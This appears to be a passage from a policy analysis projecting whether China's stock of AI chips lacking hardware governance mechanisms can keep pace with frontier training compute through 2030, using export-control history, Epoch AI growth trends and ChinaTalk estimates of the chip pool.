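# Projecting whether China's ungoverned AI compute keeps pace with frontier training compute

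## The question and the quantities it compares

AI chips are processors that perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions behind a modern AI model in parallel. A developer may need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model and more to run it for users, which is called inference. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, and researchers and members of Congress have since proposed also building the rules into the chips themselves. A chip could report its location, count the operations it performs, or stop working unless a regulator renews its licence.

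A mechanism of this kind constrains only the chips that have it. China has many chips without one and is adding more. If those chips are enough for a training run as large as the largest anywhere, better mechanisms in new chips will not help. Whether they are enough, and for how long, depends on how fast China's stock of ungoverned chips grows and how fast the number of chips needed for a leading training run grows.

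New chips eventually displace old ones. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimated how long chips with a built-in mechanism would take to displace chips without it. They allowed one to four years to add the mechanism to all the leading designs. Drawing on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, they then allowed 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, and longer if the growth of installed compute slows. The old chips would still work by then, but there would be too few of them to matter beside the new ones. This reasoning applies when nearly every new chip has the mechanism. A country that makes its own chips without it keeps adding to the ungoverned stock, so China needs a separate projection.

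Firmware updates and add-on hardware could add the mechanism to some chips already in service. But firmware updates generally need the manufacturer's help, and an owner who wants to avoid the rules has no reason to accept a retrofit. The companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), lists stockpiles of chips without the mechanism among the main ways around it. It adds that these stockpiles matter only where the rules are supposed to hold for everyone, and not for an agreement about what one company does with particular chips.

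### What belongs to the pool

Ungoverned compute means AI chips whose use is not constrained by any hardware mechanism or enforceable reporting duty, regardless of how their owners acquired them. The pool is all the ungoverned compute that Chinese organisations can use.

China's AI compute comes from several sources. Chinese firms bought Nvidia and AMD chips legally before successive US rules blocked exports of each model. Huawei and about ten smaller companies sell chips of Chinese design, some of which depend on foreign parts that their makers stockpiled. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million pieces of silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Smugglers bring in chips that the US rules prohibit. Chinese companies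 also rent chips in foreign data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, and use them remotely.

Rented chips should be listed separately in any table, because a change of law can take them out of the pool even if the chips stay where they are. One such change is a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator can also need a licence to use chips already on site for that purpose.

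Ungoverned compute can be easy to trace. A chip in a well-known Alibaba data centre, for example, can still train whatever its owner likes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced worldwide to the company that owns them, and could probably trace much of the rest, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. That figure puts an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is a poor guide to the size of the ungoverned pool, which also includes traceable chips.

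The same distinction determines how to count a licensed H200, the Nvidia chip that Washington agreed in January 2026 to let China buy. Under the rule, exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, certify that no military-linked or blacklisted organisation will have access, and obtain a description of how the customer screens remote users. The checks after delivery are weak. As CNAS points out, one Chinese firm can pass chips to another or rent them out over the cloud, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the military and security services, so the customer's reports provide little assurance. CNAS adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, "could require" location verification, which means that the rule did not. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls in general assume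 that someone can verify end use after the sale but do not provide the means to do so. An H200 without a mechanism therefore counts as ungoverned compute from the time it arrives, even though its sale was lawful.

A pending bill, the Chip Security Act, would change this for some chips. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require a security mechanism on covered chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", within a year of enactment. The requirement would not apply to chips already in China that stay where they are.

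Much of the American literature calls the holder of such a pool an adversary. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the controls as designed to keep "adversaries" from developing advanced AI. That is the viewpoint of US policy, and the arithmetic does not depend on it. The method would work for any state with chips that an agreement does not cover, including the United States.

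### The units

A stock is the number of chips in use at a date, and a flow is the number added in a year. If a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, adds 500,000 and scraps 100,000, its stock grows to 1,400,000, a factor of 1.4. If the flow doubles to 1,000,000 the next year and scrapping stays the same, the stock grows to 2,300,000, a factor of about 1.64. A headline about Chinese chip output doubling describes the flow, so an analyst who treats that doubling as the growth of the stock will overstate the stock's growth.

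Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure compute, so estimates use H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023. The supply-side estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, follows Epoch AI in comparing chips at 8-bit precision. On that scale, an H20, a slower Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, counts for about 0.15 H100e, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers probably bought come to about 224,000 H100e. H100e is a fair unit for training but a poor one for inference, which means running trained models for users, because it ignores memory. The H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference.

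US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations, so its TPP is about 16,000 in both cases. Dividing a chip's TPP by 16,000 gives its approximate H100e, so a chip with a TPP of 4,000 is about a quarter of an H100.

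Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and its utilisation is the share of that peak it delivers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The frontier training run at a given date is the one with the most training compute.

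### How the controls shaped the pool, 2022 to 2024

The first broad US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. BIS officials explained them as part of an effort to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022). The rule applied to a chip only if it reached two limits, an arithmetic performance of 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and an interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours) of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a TPP of about 5,000 and a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second.

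Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips while leaving their arithmetic speed almost unchanged. The A800 was an A100 with its bandwidth cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with a similar cut. ChinaTalk counts each H800 as one full H100, so its H100e figures don't reflect the cut.

BIS closed this route in October 2023. The National Law Review reported that the new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth and instead judged chips by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the changes were meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one prohibited chip. The lower of the rule's two tiers started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, according to Export Compliance Daily. The A800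 and H800 far exceeded these thresholds.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the US export-control thresholds. At 0.15 H100e, the chip has a TPP of about 2,370, and its die area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a performance density of about 2.9, both just below the limits. Nvidia sold it in China until April 2025. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI chip's logic die, which made any memory that Chinese chipmakers had already stockpiled more valuable to them.

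Each version of the rules left lawful chips in China: A100s from before October 2022, A800s and H800s from the following year, then H20s. Nvidia now offers software, Fleet Intelligence, that can verify where its more recent chips are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works through a program installed on the server, so it can't verify the location of a chip whose operator doesn't install the program.

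### The growth-ratio test

Let P be the pool in H100e, and let F be the frontier requirement, the number of H100e needed to complete the frontier training run in a fixed time, say 90 days, at a fixed utilisation. With time and utilisation fixed, F grows at the same rate as frontier training compute. If developers spread their runs over more months, F grows more slowly than the FLOP count, and an analyst who overlooks this will conclude too early that the pool is too small for a frontier run.

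Say the pool grows by a factor p each year and the requirement by a factor f. After t years the pool is P × pᵗ and the requirement is F × fᵗ, so the ratio P/F changes by a factor of p/f each year. A pool that can match the frontier today loses that ability when the two are equal, and solving for t gives

t = ln(P/F) / ln(f/p).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool is 1,000,000 H100e and grows by half each year (p = 1.5), while the frontier run needs 250,000 H100e and that requirement triples each year (f = 3). The ratio starts at 4 and halves each year, so the formula gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 years until it reaches 1.

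| Year | Pool (H100e) | Frontier requirement (H100e) | Ratio | Pool minus requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 4 | +750,000 |
| 1 | 1,500,000 | 750,000 | 2 | +750,000 |
| 2 | 2,250,000 | 2,250,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,375,000 | 6,750,000 | 0.5 | −3,375,000 |

The starting figures enter only through a logarithm, so a pool twice as large would have kept up for one more year. The growth factors matter more, particularly when they are close together. With p = 2.5 instead of 1.5, the pool would keep up for 7.6 years instead of two. If p equals or exceeds f, a pool that matches the frontier never falls behind. For a pool that starts below the frontier and grows faster than it, the same formula gives the time to catch up.

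The test overstates what the pool can do, because it assumes that every chip could join a single run. Real chips are spread across many buildings and owners, and many are busy serving users. If only a quarter of the invented pool could work together, the usable ratio would be 1 at the start and the time remaining would be zero.

### Ratio, gap and capability

A falling ratio is easy to confuse with a growing absolute gap. In the table, the ratio halves between year 0 and year 1 while the pool's surplus stays at 750,000. One measure can even improve while the other worsens. Suppose a pool of 100,000 H100e triples each year while a requirement of 1,000,000 doubles. After one year, the ratio has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, but the shortfall has grown from 900,000 to 1,700,000. Someone who tracked only the shortfall would conclude that the pool was falling behind, even though it would catch up in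 under six years at those rates.

The answer also depends on whether China's compute is compared with total US compute or with the largest single training run. CNAS argues that if US compute keeps roughly tripling each year while chip exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will widen. That argument is sound as a comparison of national totals, but it doesn't settle whether China could match the largest training run, which uses only part of any country's chips.

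The pool can fall permanently behind the frontier and still become able to train more capable models. In year 0 of the table, the frontier model needed 250,000 H100e. By year 3, the pool has half the compute that the current frontier model requires, but 13.5 times what the year 0 model needed. This comparison leaves out better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

Which of these measures matters most depends on where one thinks the danger lies. Aarne and Petrie hold that it is probably enough to govern the frontier as it advances. They argue that better algorithms help large developers too, so those with the most compute stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On that view, the ratio matters most. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers models that would be catastrophically dangerous in anyone's hands, and warns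 that even if most chips are easy to track, a sufficient absolute number of untracked ones could support a large unmonitored training run. A falling ratio is little reassurance against that risk. Aarne and Petrie's argument also requires defence to keep pace with attack at each level of capability, which counting chips cannot establish.

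## How fast frontier training compute grows

The growth-ratio test needs a value for f, the factor by which the frontier requirement grows each year. Almost every published estimate of f comes from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 AI models, so two estimates that agree may draw on the same data. For instance, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth at 4.1x a year since 2010, but it also comes from Epoch AI.

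### The measured trend

To estimate a trend, an analyst plots each model's training compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. A slope of 0.7 powers of ten a year means that compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, each year and doubles every 5.2 months. To see how much the slope depends on particular models, the analyst resamples the models at random many times, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the line each time. The 90 per cent interval is the range that holds the middle 90 per cent of these slopes.

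The result depends on which models go into the sample. With data up to May 2024, Epoch AI obtained these rates:

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5–11.8x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
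| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

A notable model here is one with a highly cited paper, a record benchmark result, historical importance or many users. A frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

The 9.5x figure is the least useful for projection because language models started small and grew very quickly until about 2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Growth in the frontier series also slowed, around 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers had until then used far less compute than the available hardware allowed, and that further growth required large dedicated clusters. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing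 systems that used enormous compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Growth after 2018 is 4.2x a year without them and 3.3x with them.

Epoch AI summarised its results as growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. It checked them against GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The institute's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, which fall between the two projections. The data behind the 4x and 5x rates already included both models, which weakens the test. Using only data from before GPT-3, the institute would have projected growth of between 3x and 7x a year.

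Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, also gives 5x for models among the five largest.

Fourfold annual growth is the cautious assumption for projecting China's pool. If f is too high, the projection shows the pool falling behind too soon, and a regulator may dismiss it too early. Fourfold is the bottom of the current interval and close to the 4.2x rate for all frontier models after 2018. It is also close to the growth rate between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate. Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,700 times the compute used for GPT-3 just over five years earlier, or growth of about 4.3x a year.

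These intervals all measure how precisely the data determine the past growth rate. None allows for a change of trend, so the future growth rate could fall well outside them.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, using faster chips and training for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew by 1.69x a year (80 per cent interval 1.50–1.91x), the speed of each chip by 1.41x (1.36–1.48x) and the length of the run by 1.53x (1.37–1.71x). On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same kind of models, because many models lack data on at least one factor.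 Epoch AI left out utilisation, which may have risen by about 10 per cent a year, because it had estimates for only 22 models.

The first two factors can keep growing as long as chipmakers deliver, but run length is limited because a developer who trains for too long ends up with an outdated model. Suppose a company wants a model finished by a given date. It can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Let T be the length of the run in years and g the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve. Starting T years before the deadline gives the run T years of computing, but with technology only e^(−gT) times as good as it will be at the deadline. The product T × e^(−gT) is greatest when T = 1/g.

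Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x. Their combined growth rate is g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the best run length is 1/g, or about 0.71 years. This matches Epoch's central estimate of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Since 2020, frontier language model training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year (90 per cent interval 1.3–1.5x). At that rate, they would reach the best length around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

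Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a looser limit, treating runs much longer than a year as unlikely. If training runs kept lengthening by 1.4x a year, frontier runs would last a full year around 2029. The same analysis estimates that training compute has grown 4.8x a year since 2020 (4.1–5.6x), based on 42 language models. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, that growth would fall to about 3.4x a year (4.8 / 1.4).

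That division uses trends from two different sets of models, so it needs a check. Epoch AI also calculated how much compute the hardware behind each of the 19 models with known run lengths would have delivered in exactly one year. The fitted trend was growth of 3.2x a year, with a wide interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. But elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows 2.4x a year. That is the product of the chip-count and chip-speed trends above (1.69 × 1.41), which come from a different sample with gaps in it. Epoch AI does not reconcile the two estimates. Growth is therefore likely to be between 2.4x and 3.4x a year once run lengths level off, unless developers expand their clusters faster.

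The limit has a moderate effect on a projection to 2030 because it applies to only part of the period. If compute grew at 4.8x a year until mid-2027 and 3.4x a year afterwards, growth from mid-2025 to mid-2030 would average 3.9x a year. With 2.4x in the later years, the average would be 3.2x. A projection of 4x a year to 2030 therefore already assumes that clusters keep growing at about 3.4x a year, the faster of the two later rates.

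### Whether the trend still holds

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model it had released earlier that year. Every previous GPT had used more than the one before, usually by a factor of about 100 per whole-numbered generation. Had GPT-5 kept to that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

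Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to improvements in post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In post-training, developers refine the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From about September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

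OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments and training problems than it had, and it was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its old growth trend, "though perhaps not for long". Post-training compute was growing so fast, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further gains would then again require larger compute budgets.

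GPT-5 was less of an exception than it seemed, because most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The largest runs kept growing, but they did not always produce the best models. The frontier training run, as defined here, can therefore use more compute than the run behind the most capable model. A pool of ungoverned compute in China may be large enough to train the most capable model even if it is too small for the frontier run.

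Very little evidence on individual training runs has appeared since Grok 4. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, and there is no published estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having limited data on closed models after early 2025, so the 5x figure on Epoch's November dashboard mostly describes growth up to early 2025. A recent slowdown would also not show up quickly in a fitted line, since 27 months of data left an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x in the table above.

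The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. That is twice Grok 4's compute, so frontier compute would have reached it by mid-2026 even if it grew only 2x a year. But the question resolves based on developers' statements or outside estimates such as Epoch AI's, so a developer could train a model that large without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it.

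Outsiders can observe the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures of its data centres' electrical power to estimate that the company's compute grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a factor of 17 in two years. Epoch AI also tracks the compute of the largest single data centre at any given time, which has grown by 3.3x a year since August 2024. That trend rests on ten observations, and simulated errors in the data produced rates from 2.3x to 5.1x. The largest data centre now is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100e. At the utilisation in the earlier worked example, the whole site could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nine times the total used to train Grok 4.

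So developers have had the means to stay on the trend, but they may not have used them for a single run. Several companies share Colossus 2, and a large site may never work as one training cluster. However, developers trained GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one cluster, so the largest site does not strictly limit the size of a training run.

### What "training compute" leaves out

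Published estimates of training compute cover the final run, which produces the released model. Developers spend far more on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with companies' spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed the spending in stock-market filings.

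A company that follows others can skip some of the experiments, because the leaders' results show what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, a pool of compute just large enough for the final run would not support all the development of a frontier model, unless its owners could copy nearly everything else.

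Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate attempted answers, and chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed in inference than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and a much lower one for reinforcement learning. A run with a large reinforcement-learning stage therefore needs more chips, or the same chips for longer, than a run with the same FLOP count that is mostly pre-training. If that stage keeps growing, the number of H100e used for a frontier run will grow faster than training compute.

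It has also become harder to decide which compute counts toward a training run. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it would raise the figures for many recent models, and probably for Chinese models trained on the output of American ones too.

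Inference for users also takes chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A company whose total compute quadruples may therefore have much less than four times as much available for its next model. A workable convention for projections is to count the pre-training and post-training of the released model, leave out experiments and borrowed data, and apply the same rule to Chinese and American models.

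### Chips, money and power

Frontier training compute can't grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips forever. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. It estimates that additions of new capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, with some signs of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. If additions keep growing at 2.5x a year, growth in total capacity will also settle towards 2.5x, so total capacity is unlikely to keep growing at its recent rate unless chip production accelerates.

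If the compute used for a frontier training run grows 4x a year while world compute grows 2.5x, the run's share of world compute grows 1.6x a year, or about tenfold in five years. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research, and about a tenth of the research compute went to final training runs, those runs used roughly 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of world compute. This result is rough and combines figures from different years, but ten times that share is still only 5 to 7 per cent. The world will therefore probably have enough chips for training runs to keep growing 4x a year until 2030, but the developer would have to give a much larger part of its own compute to a single model, leaving less for experiments and customers.

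OpenAI's own compute may also grow more slowly. The leading developers have expanded their compute about 4x a year, while world capacity has tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the total and kept up that pace, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. The gap between their growth rate and the industry's would have to narrow long before then. Epoch AI estimates that for the whole industry to grow 4x a year, world spending on AI chips and data centres, which was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, would have to more than double every year.

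Money is the tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, and *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar improves by 1.49x a year. If that improvement continues and training compute grows by 4x a year, the cost of the largest run would grow by about 2.7x a year and reach about $70 billion in mid-2030. If compute grows by 3x a year, that run would cost about $17 billion, and at 2x about $2 billion. For comparison, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to all its computing in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and is growing by 4x a year. A company whose spending grows that fast could conceivably fund a $70 billion run, but only if its revenue and funding from investors keep up. The largest cloud companies, which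 build most of the data centres, have less financial slack than before. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, they must draw on reserves or borrow.

Electricity may limit the largest runs before chip supply does. Epoch AI and the research organisation EPRI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, while the largest data centres today draw about one gigawatt. A developer could spread such a run over several sites. The size of single sites is fairly predictable in the near term, because satellite images and permits show what is being built. Epoch AI expects no data centre much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects a return to trend around the start of 2028, when it projects that Meta's Hyperion site will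 have 3.7 million H100e. It considers growth above the 3.3x trend unlikely through 2028.

The most thorough study of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), which examined power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the delay as chips exchange results during training). It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chip production as the next. Latency would stop growth only at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) also found that existing trends could continue to 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown, and the automation of AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. Both studies show that such runs are feasible, but not that companies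 will pay for them.

*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now, so that a few years' worth of scaling would take two decades. Measured on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall from 4x a year to about 1.4x to 1.6x. Average growth from mid-2025 to mid-2030 would be about 2.2x a year if the slowdown began in mid-2027, and about 3.3x if it began in mid-2029.

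### Three frontier paths to mid-2030

The projection uses three growth rates because neither the recent past nor the next few years support a single one. All three start from Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025.

| Mid-year | 2x a year (FLOP) | 3x a year (FLOP) | 4x a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
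| 2027 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹ |

The 4x path assumes that training compute keeps growing at the low end of its estimated historical rate. It passes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, about when Epoch AI thought a training run of that size would be feasible, and reaches two and a half times that amount by mid-2030. This path requires clusters that keep growing at the faster measured rate, a developer willing to put a far larger share of its compute into one model, and tens of billions of dollars for the run.

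On the 3x path, run lengths level off around 2027 and clusters grow at the slower measured rate. Training compute grows about as fast as the largest single data centre and ends somewhat below the 2024 feasibility estimate. This path is the most plausible of the three because it requires neither an economic boom nor a sudden stop.

In the 2x path, growth slows early because investors withdraw, power runs short, or developers find that extra chips are more useful for reinforcement learning and inference than for larger final training runs. World chip output has recently grown faster than this, so a company could follow the path while using a shrinking share of the world's compute.

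The shared starting point may be too low, because someone may already have completed a larger run without publishing its size. If the true figure for mid-2025 was twice as high, the 4x path would reach each level in the table half a year earlier, and the 2x path a full year earlier. The choice of growth rate matters more, since by mid-2030 the highest path is 32 times the lowest.

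## Choosing a starting figure for the pool

The growth-ratio test also needs a value for P, the size of the pool at the start. An analyst can use a published estimate instead of counting every chip, as long as the estimate lists each source of chips separately, because the sources grow at different rates and some of the figures will need correcting later.

Aqib Zakaria's April 2026 supply-side count for ChinaTalk gives about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

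| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

### How firm each part is

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the pool, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts and sold special versions of their chips in China. Zakaria took the numbers from Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that Epoch AI divides chipmakers' total sales among owners using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The division is least precise for the A100, because Nvidia sold the same version everywhere. The count excludes pending H200 orders, so an analyst can add licensed H200s later without double-counting.

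Huawei produced about 78 per cent of the Chinese-made compute, with roughly 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. The number of chips is less uncertain than their speed, because the conversion to H100e relies on advertised performance that few outsiders have tested. If Huawei's chips delivered half the advertised performance, the total would fall by 350,000 H100e. Chips that Huawei has yet to assemble from stockpiled parts count as future production.

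For smuggling in 2024, Zakaria used a CNAS median of 140,000 chips and treated each as one H100. For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, many thousands of times, and records the spread of results. The median was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The estimate is not firm, since one news story raised it by 30 per cent. Epoch AI puts smuggling through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million), and documented cases alone come to nearly 300,000.

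Rented compute is the least certain part of the pool. Zakaria simulated it from reports of particular data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added a multiplier to account for data centres that nobody has found. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

Excluding the rented chips leaves about 1.8 million H100e in China, which is the baseline to project from. ChinaTalk published this figure in April 2026, but it describes the end of 2025 because the smuggling estimate stops there and the figures for several small Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025.

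The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's overall range are the sums of the low and high ends of the four ranges. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. Adding the ranges for chips held in China the same way gives 1.1 to 3.0 million H100e. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares narrows the range to roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million.

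Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100e and says this would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is close to the baseline, but ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for legal imports and Huawei, so only the smuggling estimates differ much in method.

### The estimate from demand

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how many chips China's AI workloads need. He put inference at the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. The largest item was 50,000 for businesses that use AI models through their own software, which he set at about 40 per cent of the American level. Another 45,000 covered surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure he was least confident in. Because inference chips are idle for part of the day, he assumed they are busy 55 per cent of the time, which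 raised the requirement to 431,000.

To estimate training compute, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised this by half for probable under-reporting, then scaled it up to cover twenty organisations, their experiments and other kinds of model. The result was about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips are active for four months a year and busy for 80 per cent of that time, this training would require about 128,000 H100e.

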